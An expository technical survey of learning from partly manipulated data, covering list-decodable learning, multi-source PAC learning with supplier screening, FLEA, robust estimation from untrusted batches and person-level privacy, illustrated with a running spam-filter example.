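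Suppose the company only wants to know the average length of its honest messages, and the adversary supplies half of its 100,000 messages. The honest messages average 200 words, and the adversary's messages vary in length in the same way around an average of 700. The company sees two groups of equal size, but it would see the same two groups if honest messages averaged 700 words and the adversary had invented the shorter ones. Any single estimate is off by at least 250 words in one of these cases, however many messages the company collects. If the adversary controls more than half, it can produce the same data by behaving honestly on some of its turns.

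The list "200 or 700", however, contains a good answer in both cases. Balcan and colleagues introduced this approach, called *list-decodable learning*, in 2008. The learner outputs at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. An adversary with 80% of the data could invent four false groups, each as large as the honest one, so the list would need five entries.

A short list is enough because manipulated examples close to the honest ones can shift the answer only a little, while those far away form separate groups. A group is a serious candidate only if it is about as large as the honest share, so there can be only a few. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm for general problems gives every example its own answer and penalises the size of the ellipse that contains all the answers. It then tests whether an average of many other examples' answers would suit each example nearly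 as well as its own answer does, where "many" means at least half the number of honest examples. An example that fails this test loses weight. Honest examples pass fairly well because there are enough other honest examples to average over, so they lose weight on average at most half as fast as the data as a whole.

Suppose the goal is to estimate an average, a share h of the data is honest, and honest vectors have variance at most σ² in every direction. Given at least d/h examples, where d is the number of features, the algorithm produces a list of order 1/h candidates, and one of them is very probably within a distance of order σ·√(ln(2/h)/h) of the true average. With 20% honest data, this distance is about 3.4σ, leaving out the constant. It does not depend on d, whereas a single honest message with 10,000 features can easily be 100σ from the average. If at least 51% of the data are honest,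 one candidate is enough.

For filters, the approach achieves much less. Charikar and colleagues note that their general bound is "essentially vacuous" for linear classification, because a classifier with all weights at zero already meets it. Word lists show that the difficulty is fundamental. Suppose that every honest message contains exactly one of the 100 words, all equally common, and that the adversary supplies half of the examples. It sends the same mix of messages with the opposite labels, so the honest and false messages do not form separate groups. Every word then has as many spam labels as legitimate ones, whichever of the 2¹⁰⁰ word lists is the target. Any one filter has an error of at most 10% for only about 2 × 10¹³ of these targets, so a list of filters that always included one this accurate would need more than 10¹⁶ entries.

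### A few messages that the company trusts

A list of candidates is of little use to a company that has to run one filter. Charikar and colleagues therefore also defined the *semi-verified model*, in which the learner receives a large untrusted dataset and a small number of verified examples from the honest distribution. The learner should need only on the order of log m verified examples to choose among m candidates. In the message-length example, a handful would normally be enough.

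The reverse also holds. Suppose a method works with three verified examples when 20% of the untrusted data are honest. The company can then run it on a few hundred random triples from the untrusted data, using each triple in place of the verified examples. About one triple in 125 is entirely honest, so the answers very probably include a good one.

An answer chosen from a list can be no better than the list's best entry. According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only inaccurate lists, and semi-verified learners inherited the lists' errors. How best to combine a few verified examples with many doubtful ones is an open question even for estimating averages. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the semi-verified model to classification, specifically to learning threshold functions from crowdsourced labels.

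By the formula for clean data, about 740 trusted messages guarantee with 99% confidence that the company's word-list filter has an error of at most 10%. This is below the deterministic floor, which is 11.1% at a manipulation rate of 10%. The untrusted messages are therefore worth using only if they reduce the number of trusted messages the company needs.

In the attack with lists A and B, the untrusted data greatly reduce the number of trusted messages the company needs. They leave only one question open, and one trusted invoice is enough to settle it. Since a ninth of the honest mail is invoices, 40 trusted messages include at least one invoice with 99% probability. But the reduction depends on the attack. If the adversary controls half of the data and sends the same mail with opposite labels, the untrusted labels carry no information, and the company needs all 740 trusted messages.

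The main assumption behind the list is that the honest share is at least as large as the learner supposes. The company cannot determine this share from the data. If the share is smaller than supposed, the list may contain no good answer. The company can usually detect this with the trusted sample, because every candidate then does badly on it.

A fault in the trusted sample is harder to notice. The sample must come from the same mail that the filter will handle, and the labels must be right. A company might take the sample from its employees' inboxes and have two people label each message independently, which would catch most labelling mistakes. But if the employees never receive invoices, the sample contains none, and lists A and B do equally well on it. The company then picks one arbitrarily, and its test on the trusted messages shows no errors.

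## Keeping sources apart and filtering out the manipulated ones

A company can do without a trusted sample if it knows which messages came from the same source. Suppose again that ten senders, now the company's suppliers, each send 10,000 of the 100,000 messages, and the adversary controls one of them.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that this knowledge is enough to get past the limit. If more than half of the suppliers are honest and their messages all come from the same mail, a learner can bring its error arbitrarily close to that of the best rule in the class, provided that each supplier sends enough messages. The theorem covers every class of finite VC dimension and doesn't assume margins or clusters. It also holds when no rule in the class fits the honest mail perfectly, because it bounds the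 *excess error*, which is the hypothesis's error minus that of the best rule in the class. In the running example the target makes no mistakes, so excess error and error are the same.

### What the adversary may replace

Each of N suppliers provides m messages, and the adversary may replace all the messages from a fraction α of the suppliers. In the example, N is 10, m is 10,000 and α is 10%.

A *fixed-set adversary* controls particular suppliers from the start, as hackers would after breaking into one supplier's systems. A *flexible-set adversary* first sees all ten original datasets and then picks the one to replace, so it can also remove an unusually informative one. Both know the real mail, the target and the learning algorithm, and see the honest suppliers' messages before writing their own.

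Neither adversary can tamper with any other supplier's messages, and everything that follows depends on this. If an adversary could insert 1,000 false messages into each of the ten datasets, the manipulated share would again be 10%, but α would be 100% and the theorem would provide no guarantee.

### Comparing suppliers with each other

The learner compares two suppliers by their *discrepancy*. It measures each rule's error rate on each supplier's messages, and the discrepancy is the largest difference between the two rates for any rule in the class. If the discrepancy is small, every rule has about the same error rate on both datasets, so it hardly matters which one the company trains on.

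The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of suppliers.
2. Keep a supplier if its discrepancy is below a threshold for at least half of the other suppliers. With ten suppliers, this means at least five others.
3. Pool the messages of the suppliers that remain and run ERM on them.

The threshold has to allow for chance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound, the error rates of all |H| rules on m clean messages are within

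s(m) = √( ln(2|H|/δ′) / (2m) )

of their true values, except with probability δ′. For the word lists and 10,000 messages, s is 6.2 percentage points if δ′ is 0.05%, which keeps the total risk of failure below 1%. Two honest suppliers can then differ by at most twice as much, so the threshold is 12.5 points.

In the attack with lists A and B, a ninth of the honest mail is legitimate invoices, and the manipulated supplier sends 10,000 invoices labelled "spam". List A mislabels none of an honest supplier's messages and all of the manipulated supplier's. The discrepancy is therefore 100 points, and the company drops the manipulated supplier. Two honest suppliers typically differ by about 0.4 points, only because one happens to have sent a few more invoices than the other.

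The adversary could instead send ordinary mail and mislabel only the invoices. The discrepancy between its data and the honest suppliers' data would then be about 11 points, and the company would keep it. But the adversary would contribute only about 1,100 wrong labels, against 10,000 right ones from the other nine suppliers, so ERM would still return list A.

### Why this works

The first of the proof's two parts is that every honest supplier survives. By Hoeffding's inequality, all honest suppliers are, with high probability, within the threshold of each other. In that case, if at least six of the ten suppliers are honest, each honest one has at least five honest neighbours, which is enough to survive.

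The second part limits the harm from a manipulated supplier that also survives. To survive, it must be close to at least five others, and at most three of these can be manipulated, so at least one is honest. For every rule, the error rate on the manipulated supplier's messages is therefore within 2s of the rate on that honest supplier's messages, and so within 3s of the true rate. For the word lists, 3s is 18.7 points, but the supplier makes up only a tenth of the pool, so it shifts the pooled error rate of any list by at most 1.9 points.

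The 90,000 honest messages measure every list's error to within 2.0 points. Altogether, the pooled error rate of every list is within 3.9 points of the truth. ERM may overrate the list it picks by this much and underrate the best list by the same amount, so its excess error is at most 7.8%. In general, the bound is

2·s((1 − α)Nm) + 6α·s(m),

with slightly different values of δ′ in the two terms. Both terms go to zero as m grows, whatever the adversary does.

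Here are the guarantees for ten suppliers and a fixed-set adversary, with 99% confidence, next to the floor for a deterministic filter when the company has only a single stream:

| Manipulated suppliers | 10,000 messages each | 1,000,000 messages each | Single-stream floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 0.39% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.8% | 0.78% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 1.2% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 1.6% | 42.9% |
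| 4 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 66.7% |

The table stops at four manipulated suppliers because the argument doesn't hold for five. If every message contains exactly one of the 100 words, five manipulated suppliers can send the same kind of mail as the five honest ones but reverse every label. The company then sees two groups of five that fit opposite word lists, and it can't tell which group is honest by collecting more messages. Any filter has an error of at least 50% for one of the two lists.

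### How fast the error falls

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and leaving out the richness of the class, the excess error is of order

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m.

For the ten suppliers, the first term is 1/√90,000, or about 0.0033, and the second is 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001. With the constants and the richness of the class included, these become the 4.1 and 3.7 percentage points that add up to the 7.8%.

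The first term is the usual error from learning on a finite amount of honest data. The second is the error from learning from one supplier alone, multiplied by the adversary's share. When α is zero, the error rate is the usual one for Nm clean messages. The learner doesn't need to know α, so a company that screens its suppliers as a precaution loses almost no statistical accuracy if they all turn out to be honest.

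Konstantinov and colleagues see the rate as a reason to share data. By the same kind of calculation, an honest supplier that trained a filter on only its own 10,000 messages would have an excess error of at most 12.2%. In the pool, that bound falls to 7.8%, even though one other member is working against the supplier.

A flexible-set adversary costs a little more. Because it picks its victims after seeing the data, the honest messages must give accurate error rates for every possible choice of nine suppliers. There are only ten such choices, and the guarantee rises from 7.8% to 7.9%. With many suppliers there are far more choices, and the second term of the rate becomes α^(1/4)/√m. At an α of 1% this is about 32 times larger than α/√m. Konstantinov and colleagues believe that the fourth root comes from their method of proof and not from the problem itself. (Their proof does in fact give something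 closer to a square root, because they bound the number of choices rather generously.)

### What happens if the company pools first

A company that merges the ten datasets before applying a robust learning method, as many would, cannot guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that for any learner that merges the data first, there is a distribution of mail and a fixed-set adversary for which the error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)) with probability above 1/20, whatever N and m are. For the ten suppliers, this bound is about 1.4%.

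The proof adapts the argument with lists A and B to suppliers. Suppose invoices make up α/(2(1 − α)) of the mail, which is 5.6% here. Together, the nine honest suppliers send about 5,000 correctly labelled invoices. The adversary counts them and sends exactly as many with the wrong label. It uses the rest of its 10,000 messages for correctly labelled lottery mail. The merged dataset is then the same whether A or B is the target.

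For at least one of the two lists, the learner's expected error is then at least half of 5.6%. The error from invoices cannot exceed 5.6%, so it must be at least 1.4% with probability at least one third. The adversary also needs enough places to match all the honest invoices, and a tail bound shows it has them with probability above 3/20. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives 1/20.

These numbers are low because they have to hold for every N and m, even for two suppliers with one message each. At the company's scale, even if invoices made up 10.8% of the mail, the adversary would have enough places about 99.9% of the time. For one of the lists, a deterministic filter would then have an error of 10.8%, almost the Kearns–Li floor, about half the time.

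The adversary in this proof is no stronger than the one the screening procedure defeats, since both control the same single supplier and send the same number of messages. So the procedure succeeds because it uses a record of who sent each message.

### Why each supplier has to grow

The second term of the rate, α/√m, does not contain N, so adding suppliers does not reduce it. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that no learner can completely make up for small datasets by recruiting more suppliers. For every learner and every N, some fixed-set adversary forces an error above α/(8m) with probability above 1/20.

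Suppose 10,000 suppliers send 10,000 messages each, the adversary controls 1,000 of these suppliers, and one honest message in 200,000 is an invoice. About 440 of the 9,000 honest suppliers then have an invoice, and almost all of those have only one. For each of these honest suppliers with an invoice, the adversary makes one of its own suppliers a twin by copying the honest supplier's entire dataset and reversing the invoice's label. The adversary's other suppliers send only correctly labeled lottery messages.

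The company now has about 440 suppliers who label invoices legitimate and 440 who label them spam, and the two groups are otherwise identical. If the data were clean, 100 million messages would contain about 500 invoices, all with the same label, so the company would know which label was correct. Getting more messages from each supplier helps, but adding suppliers does not, because the number of manipulated suppliers grows in proportion to the number of honest ones. If each supplier sent a million messages, nearly every honest supplier would have an invoice, and the adversary could make opposite-label copies of only a ninth of them.

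The adversary can do this as long as honest suppliers with an invoice are no more numerous than its own. With many suppliers, invoices can therefore make up a share of about

α / ((1 − α)m)

of the mail. With 10,000 messages per supplier and an α of 10%, this is 0.001%. With ten messages per supplier it is 1.1%. With one message per supplier it is α/(1 − α), or 11.1%, exactly the limit that Kearns and Li found for a single stream.

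This is expected, because when every supplier sends one message, a record of who sent what adds no information to the messages. The screening procedure can't help either, because even an honest lottery message and an honest invoice have a discrepancy of 100 points. The empty list gets the invoice right and the lottery message wrong.

### Between the two bounds

For the ten suppliers, the upper bound, α/√m, is 0.1%, which is 100 times the lower bound, α/m, of 0.001%. Which bound is closer to the truth depends on whether some rule fits the honest mail perfectly.

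If one does, the company can choose the list that fits the most suppliers without a mistake, rather than the one that fits the most messages. The target fits all nine honest suppliers, so the chosen list fits at least nine, of whom at least eight are honest. By the formula for clean data, a list that fits 80,000 honest messages has an error of at most 0.095% with 99% confidence, far below the 7.8% from screening. With many suppliers and a fixed α below one half, the same argument gives an error of order ln |H|/(Nm) + α·ln(1/α)/m. The second term matches the lower bound apart from the logarithm.

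With ten suppliers, this is also easy to run. The company can give each of the ten possible groups of nine to a fast learner built for clean data and keep any list that fits its whole group. In a single stream, one bad message was enough to ruin such a learner. But with 100 suppliers, ten of them manipulated, there are about 17 trillion groups of 90 to try. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) uses such a search for suppliers who share a target but not the same mail, and conjectures that any fast replacement would need far more examples.

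Real mail, however, contains honest mistakes. If each supplier mislabelled even one message, no list would fit any supplier's data, and the company would have to compare error rates again. The α/√m term is then unavoidable. Suppose people disagree about a newsletter, and either slightly more or slightly less than half of them call it spam. The number of spam labels in an honest dataset of 10,000 newsletters varies by about 50 either way. The adversary can exploit this variation by choosing its own suppliers' counts to conceal which label is more common. This works however many suppliers there are, provided the error rates of the two choices differ by no more than about 0.14 percentage points. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) cites the corresponding limit for estimating a frequency, proved by Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant.

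The upper bound has since come down to nearly this level. For a class of VC dimension d, the second term of Konstantinov and colleagues' bound is really of order α·√(d/m), because they require each supplier's error rates to be accurate for all rules at once. Jain and Orlitsky (2020), in *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches*, removed the factor √d. For any one rule, an honest supplier's error rate is off by only about 1/√m, and the median over all suppliers is a good estimate of the true rate. An honest supplier may stray far from the median on a few unlucky rules, but many suppliers will not stray on the same rule unless some of them are manipulated. Their learner looks for rules on which this happens and removes suppliers until it no longer does. The excess error is then of order

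α·√(ln(1/α)/m),

for any α up to 40%. With an α of 10%, 10,000 messages per supplier and a VC dimension of 100, this is about 0.15%, compared with 1% for α·√(d/m), before constants in both cases.

The improvement requires many suppliers, on the order of d/α² up to logarithmic factors. That is about 10,000 in the example, so a company with ten suppliers would not benefit. The general method is also computationally inefficient because it searches through all the rules. Jain and Orlitsky gave a polynomial-time version for rules that accept a limited number of intervals on a line, but it needs about √m/α times as many suppliers.

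### The cost of comparing suppliers

Finding a discrepancy is an ERM problem. To find the rule whose error rate on supplier 1's data most exceeds its error rate on supplier 2's, the company reverses all of supplier 1's labels, merges the two datasets and looks for the rule with the fewest mistakes. A rule that fits the merged data well is wrong about most of supplier 1's original labels and right about most of supplier 2's. If both suppliers are honest, the merged data contain the same kinds of message with opposite labels, so no rule can do much better than chance. If the best rule has error rates of e₁ on the reversed labels and e₂ on supplier 2's labels, the difference between its error rates on the two original datasets is 1 − (e₁ + e₂).

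The company then repeats this with the roles swapped and takes the larger difference. Ten suppliers form 45 pairs, so it needs 90 runs of ERM, and a thousand would need about a million. For weighted filters, each run is NP-hard, so in practice people use a fast approximation such as logistic regression. This weakens the guarantee in one direction, because an approximate search may miss the rule on which two suppliers differ most and make a manipulated supplier look closer to the honest ones than it is.

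The thresholds are a bigger obstacle. Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *FLEA*, two of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, describe the earlier procedure as "mostly of theoretical interest" because it drops only suppliers that it can be certain about. The threshold they used for classes of VC dimension d is

√( (8d·ln(2em/d) + 8·ln(8N/δ)) / m ).

For ten suppliers with 10,000 messages each, a VC dimension of 100 and a δ of 10%, this comes to 71 percentage points. The figure for the word lists is 12.5 points only because the number of lists is finite.

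Iofinova and colleagues split each of four standard datasets into five sources, manipulated two of the five, and reported the accuracy under the worst of eleven adversaries. On the largest dataset, which has about 49,000 census records, accuracy was 66.2% when training on everything, 69.3% with the 2020 procedure, and 70.3% when training only on the honest sources. On the three smaller datasets, the 2020 procedure gave the same results as training on everything. It also made no difference in a test with 51 sources, one for each US state and the District of Columbia, with up to 10,000 census records each. With 25 of these sources manipulated, accuracy was 58.2% with or without the procedure.

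FLEA replaces the threshold with a ranking. With ten suppliers, each supplier's score is the sixth-smallest of its distances to all ten, counting the distance of zero to itself, and the company keeps the six suppliers with the lowest scores. An honest supplier has at least five honest neighbours, so its score is small. A manipulated supplier that differs from the honest ones can have at most three allies and itself at a small distance, so its score is large. The ranking needs no constants from learning theory, and in the test with 25 manipulated states it reached 74.0%, against 75.1% for training on the honest ones alone. (FLEA's distance also measures whether the two datasets would make a classifier look equally fair to men and women, which was the main purpose of the work.)

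With the ranking, the company always throws away four suppliers out of ten. If only one is manipulated, it loses 30,000 honest messages, which raises the first term of the rate by about 22%. This does much less harm than keeping a supplier whose manipulation falls just short of a 71-point threshold. The guarantee for FLEA is correspondingly cruder. The excess error falls like 1/√m, without the factor α that lowers the bound when few suppliers are bad.

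### Weighing suppliers against a trusted sample

A company that has some trusted messages doesn't need most of its suppliers to be honest. An earlier paper, *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2019), compared each supplier with a small trusted sample instead of with the other suppliers, and gave it a weight instead of keeping or dropping it.

Let dᵢ be the discrepancy between supplier i and the trusted sample, and mᵢ the number of messages from that supplier. The company picks weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to one, so as to minimise

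Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ·√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ),

and then trains on all the data, with each supplier's average loss multiplied by its weight. The formula comes from an upper bound on the error of the resulting filter. The first sum is small if the weight goes to suppliers who resemble the trusted sample. The second is small if the weight is spread in proportion to the amount of data, which reduces the effect of chance. The number λ sets the balance, and the company chooses it by testing different values on the trusted sample. A very large λ amounts to pooling everything. A λ of zero puts all the weight on the closest source, which is the trusted sample itself if the company includes it among the sources.

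Suppose ten suppliers each provide 10,000 messages, and nine have the same discrepancy while the tenth has a larger one. With λ = 1, the tenth gets no weight once its discrepancy exceeds that of the others by a third of a percentage point. Only differences between discrepancies matter, because adding the same amount to every dᵢ leaves the best weights unchanged. This helps when the trusted sample is small and somewhat unrepresentative, because such a sample raises the discrepancies of all the honest suppliers by similar amounts.

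Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on Amazon reviews of 957 products, with the task of telling positive reviews from negative ones. For each product in turn, the learner had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product. Nobody had manipulated the reviews, but reviews of a USB stick are of limited use for learning to classify reviews of a novel. The average error was 28.9% with the weights, 30.1% with the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% with all the reviews pooled. Methods that trained a separate classifier for each product and took a median of the results did worse still, at about 32.5% to 32.9%.

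In the second test, which involved actual corruption, they divided 30,000 animal photographs into 60 groups of 500. They trusted one group and corrupted up to 59 others, for example by shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures. Predicting 85 attributes under six kinds of corruption gave 510 comparisons for each number of corrupt groups. When 50 groups were corrupt, the weighted method clearly beat the trusted group alone in 442 comparisons and the median methods in at least 502, and it never did clearly worse. When all 59 were corrupt, it did as well as the trusted group alone in all 510, which is the best one could hope for.

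These results are more encouraging than those for the 2020 procedure, and they hold even when far more than half of the sources are bad. But none of the six kinds of corruption was designed to fool this method. The theory also assumes a weaker adversary, which can choose the distribution that a manipulated supplier draws from but not the individual messages.

A trusted sample without invoices again doesn't help the filter label them. Suppose a ninth of the real mail is invoices, and the manipulated suppliers send ordinary mail with only the invoice labels reversed. Honest and manipulated suppliers then both differ from the sample by 11.1 points, because list B does well on the sample but badly on an honest supplier's invoices, and the same is true of list A with a manipulated supplier. All suppliers therefore get equal weights, and the majority determines how the filter treats invoices. If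 six of the ten suppliers are manipulated, the filter gets every invoice wrong.

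## Many sources with few examples each

The screening procedure works for suppliers who each send thousands of messages. Suppose instead that the company's 100,000 messages come from 10,000 users who report ten messages each, and that the adversary controls 1,000 of these users. Ten messages are far too few to measure the error rates of 2¹⁰⁰ word lists, so the threshold for dropping a user rises above 100 percentage points, which means no user can fail the test. An honest user also couldn't train a good filter on just their own ten messages.

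Qiao and Gregory Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied a simpler task of this kind. Each honest user supplies a batch of m examples from the same unknown distribution over k outcomes, and the learner must estimate that distribution. Their motivating example is a phone keyboard that learns from millions of users which word people mean when they make a particular typo, while some group tries to plant an embarrassing correction.

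The *total error* is the sum, over all outcomes, of the gaps between the estimated and true probabilities. If the adversary controls a small share α of the users, Qiao and Valiant's method can reduce the total error to order α/√m with enough users. They also proved that no method can guarantee a total error below α/√(2m), even with infinitely many users.

### Why larger batches leave less room to hide

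Suppose users judge newsletters to be either spam or legitimate, and the company wants to know what share of these judgements are "spam". The argument with lists A and B also works with whole batches in place of single examples. An adversary can make two possible shares look the same if, for every set of possible batches, the probability that an honest batch falls in the set differs between the two shares by at most α/(1 − α). At an α of 10%, this is 11.1 percentage points, as before.

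With one judgement per user, the adversary can hide a difference of 11.1 percentage points between the two shares. With m judgements per user, the expected number of "spam" judgements in a batch differs between the two cases by m times the difference between the shares, while the chance variation in that number grows only with √m. A given difference therefore becomes easier to detect in proportion to √m, and the adversary can hide only smaller differences.

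For ten judgements per user, the adversary can hide the difference between shares of 47.75% and 52.25%. Here are the expected numbers of users:

| Newsletters a user calls spam | Honest users, if the share is 47.75% | Honest users, if the share is 52.25% | All users, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five | 3,900 | 2,900 | 3,900 |
| Five | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| More than five | 2,900 | 3,900 | 3,900 |

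If the true share is 47.75%, the adversary's 1,000 users all call more than five newsletters spam. Over 90% of them call six, seven or eight spam, as many honest users do. The adversary chooses how many of its users give each count so that the totals at every count from zero to ten are the same in both cases. The company's safest estimate is 50%, which is off by 2.25 points in either case.

The adversary could shift the pooled share by 5.2 points if its users marked all ten newsletters as spam. But only five or six of the 9,000 honest users would mark all ten as spam by chance, so a thousand such users would be easy to spot.

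Qiao and Valiant's formula rests on a simpler estimate of how fast batches become distinguishable, so it gives a lower figure than this attack achieves. With an α of 10%, the limits are:

| Examples per user | Lower bound on total error, α/√(2m) | The same bound for a single share | Error in the share that the newsletter attack forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.071 | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |
| 10 | 0.022 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
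| 100 | 0.007 | 0.35 points | 0.7 points |

The bound for a single share is half the bound on the total error, because an error in the share of "spam" judgements means an equal error in the share of "legitimate" ones.

All of these figures are distances between distributions, not classification errors. A filter gives the newsletter one label, which depends only on whether the estimated share is above or below 50%. If the true share is 80%, an estimate that is off by two points leads to the same label. If the true share is 47.75% and the filter labels the newsletter "spam", it disagrees with 52.25% of the honest judgements instead of 47.75%, an excess error of 4.5 points on newsletters. When some rule fits all the honest mail, no share is near 50%, and the lower bound from the last section was only of order α/m.

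### Two slow algorithms

To prove that an error of order α/√m is achievable, Qiao and Valiant reduce the general problem to one with two outcomes. For any set of outcomes, they count how many of the m examples in each user's batch fall into it. They then look for a probability that would produce nearly the observed distribution of counts, allowing for a share α of false batches. The true probability passes this test, and any other that passes must be within 60α/√m of it. They repeat this for all 2ᵏ sets of outcomes, then use a linear program to find one distribution over the outcomes that agrees with all the estimates.

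With 100 possible outcomes, there are about 10³⁰ sets to check. The proof also assumes that α is below 1/900, or about 0.11%, so it doesn't cover a company with 10% of its users under hostile control. Qiao and Valiant note that choosing the constants more carefully would relax this limit slightly. Even for smaller α, the guarantee is weak at realistic batch sizes. It allows an error of up to 120α/√m in the probability of a set of outcomes, whereas pooling all the data gives an error of at most α, apart from sampling error. The guarantee is better than pooling only if each user supplies more than 14,400 examples.

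Their second algorithm suits small batches. It starts with the first example in every batch. If the manipulated batches contain roughly the right mix of first examples, the overall frequencies of first examples are already a good estimate. Otherwise, some outcome is too rare among the first examples of the manipulated batches. Of the batches that begin with this outcome, a smaller share is manipulated, so the algorithm can repeat the process on their remaining examples. Since there is no way to know which case holds, the algorithm follows every branch, collects all the resulting estimates and keeps the one that best fits the data as a whole. This requires frequencies for all kᵐ possible batches, which is 10²⁰ for k = 100 outcomes and m = 10 examples per user.

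*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) gave the first of a series of faster methods. It uses the *sum-of-squares hierarchy*, which replaces a hard system of polynomial equations with a sequence of easier optimisation problems that approximate it increasingly closely. For any fixed t of at least 4, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and reaches an error of order α^(1−1/t)·√(t/m). To get close to α/√m, t has to grow with log(1/α), so the running time is no longer polynomial.

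### A filter that runs in polynomial time

Jain and Orlitsky solved the problem in polynomial time in the same month, with a filter that deletes suspicious users. It works as follows:

1. Find a set of outcomes whose frequency varies more from user to user than chance would explain.
2. Take the median of the users' frequencies for this set. Give each user a score of zero if their own frequency is close to the median, and otherwise the square of the distance.
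3. Delete users at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, until the total score falls below a fixed limit.
4. Repeat until step 1 finds no such set, then pool the examples of the users who remain.

The first step works because an adversary can't shift the average much without increasing the variance. Suppose each user judges 1,000 newsletters and honest users call 50% of them spam. If a tenth of the users are manipulated and call 60% spam, the average moves by one percentage point, and the variance between users becomes more than four times what chance would produce. If they call only 52% spam, the variance rises by about 14%, but the average moves by only 0.2 percentage points.

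A set of outcomes may have a large variance even when every batch is honest, as Chen, Li and Moitra (2020) explain in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches*. The frequency of an outcome with a probability of 50% naturally has about 25 times as much variance between batches as that of an outcome with a probability of 1%. Searching for the set with the largest variance could therefore miss an attack on the rare outcome. Jain and Orlitsky instead subtract the variance that honest batches would have, calculated from the average frequency p as p(1 − p)/m. Checking all 2ᵏ sets for the largest remainder would take too long, but a semidefinite program (a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently) finds a set whose remainder is at least 56% of the largest.

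The random deletions in step 3 remove few honest users. The limit is twenty times the largest total score that honest users are likely to have, so each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a manipulated user. Over the whole run, the filter very probably removes at most α/6 of the honest users, which is 1.7% when α is 10%.

The resulting error is of order α·√(ln(1/α)/m). At an α of 10%, the logarithm multiplies the error by only 1.5. To reach this error, the company needs on the order of k/(α²·ln(1/α)) users. Ignoring the constant, that is about 8,700 users for 200 outcomes at the same α. With fewer users, the error is of order √(k/(Nm)), the same as for clean data. The method works for any α below one half, although Jain and Orlitsky worked out the constants only for α up to 40%.

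With those constants, the filter does not work on small batches. The analysis counts a frequency as close to the median if it is within 3·√(ln(6e/α)/m), where m is the number of examples per user. At an α of 10%, this is 21 percentage points for users with 1,000 examples each, but more than 200 for users with ten. Frequencies can differ by at most 100 points, so the filter would never delete any of the company's users. Jain and Orlitsky therefore used trial runs to choose the parameters for their simulations.

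With 200 outcomes and 1,000 examples per user, the filter was nearly as accurate as an oracle that knew which batches were manipulated, even when these made up 49% of the total. The filter ran in a fraction of a second on a laptop. Jain and Orlitsky had the adversary draw its batches from a false distribution, tried several distances between that distribution and the true one, and reported the worst result. As the number of users grew, the oracle kept improving while the filter's error levelled off, as the lower bound predicts. These results are much better than the proven constants suggest. But the newsletter adversary, which fits its batches to the gaps in the honest counts, is harder to detect than one that samples from a single false distribution.

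### From outcomes to classification rules

The number of users required grows with the number of outcomes, even when all the data are clean. This is a problem if the company wants to know at which of the day's 86,400 seconds spam arrives. But the true distribution probably has a simple shape. If s polynomial pieces of degree at most r describe it well, the 2020 algorithm by Chen and colleagues needs only about s²r²/α² users, times a power of the logarithm of k. Two such curves can cross only a few times, so the learner needs accurate frequencies only for sets of a few intervals, not for all sets of seconds. *Robust Density Estimation from Batches* (2021) reduced the requirement to what would be needed with clean data, apart from logarithmic factors.

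Jain and Orlitsky used the same idea to extend the filter to classification. The outcomes are labelled messages, and the relevant sets are those on which a rule makes a particular kind of mistake, such as all messages that it classifies as legitimate but the user labels as spam. The VC dimension d limits how many essentially different sets there are, so the number of users has to grow with d, not with the number of possible messages. If the filtered data give the probability of every such set to within some margin, ERM on these data has an excess error of at most four times that margin.

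If the class is infinite, the filter still has infinitely many sets to check. Jain and Orlitsky replace them with a finite selection, chosen so that every set in the class nearly matches a selected one on the pooled data. The pool includes the adversary's examples, but most users are honest, so two sets that differ on a tiny share of the pool can differ on at most about twice that share of the honest data.

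This gives the excess error of order α·√(ln(1/α)/m) from the last section. Ignoring constants, at an α of 10% the excess error is 4.8% for ten messages per user, 1.5% for 100 and 0.5% for 1,000. The company's 10,000 users are probably too few for this guarantee, because they only just meet the requirement even when constants and logarithms are ignored.

Computing time is the other obstacle. *Robust Density Estimation from Batches* gave a polynomial-time method for rules made up of a few intervals, such as a filter that looks only at a message's length. Up to logarithmic factors, this method needs no more users than the general one. For word lists, the bound shows what is possible with the data but doesn't provide a fast way to achieve it.

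### Privacy for each user

Users may not want anyone who sees the company's estimate to work out what they reported. *Differential privacy* limits this risk by adding randomness to the result. In its person-level form, replacing all of one user's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^θ, where a smaller θ means stronger privacy. Protecting only single examples is weaker, because a user's ten reports together might still reveal something.

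In October 2026, Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that provides this guarantee with close to the smallest possible number of users. Earlier methods took exponential time, needed many more users or allowed a small probability that the privacy guarantee fails. To estimate the probability of every set of outcomes to within τ, the new algorithm needs about

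k/(τ²m) + k/(τ√m·θ) + k/θ

users, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is what clean data require without privacy. For 100 outcomes, 100 examples per user, a τ of 1% and a θ of 1, the three terms are 10,000, 1,000 and 100, so privacy adds about a tenth.

The same algorithm also tolerates a share α of fully manipulated users without needing more users in total. This holds when θ is at most 1, α is sufficiently small, and τ is at least a constant times α·√(ln(1/α)/m).

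Robustness and privacy go together here because both require that no small group of users can change the result much. Kamath and colleagues score each candidate distribution by the number of users the company would have to discard before the remaining data were consistent with a distribution close to the candidate. The algorithm picks a candidate at random, strongly favouring low scores. Replacing one user changes any score by at most one, so it has little effect on each candidate's chance of being picked.

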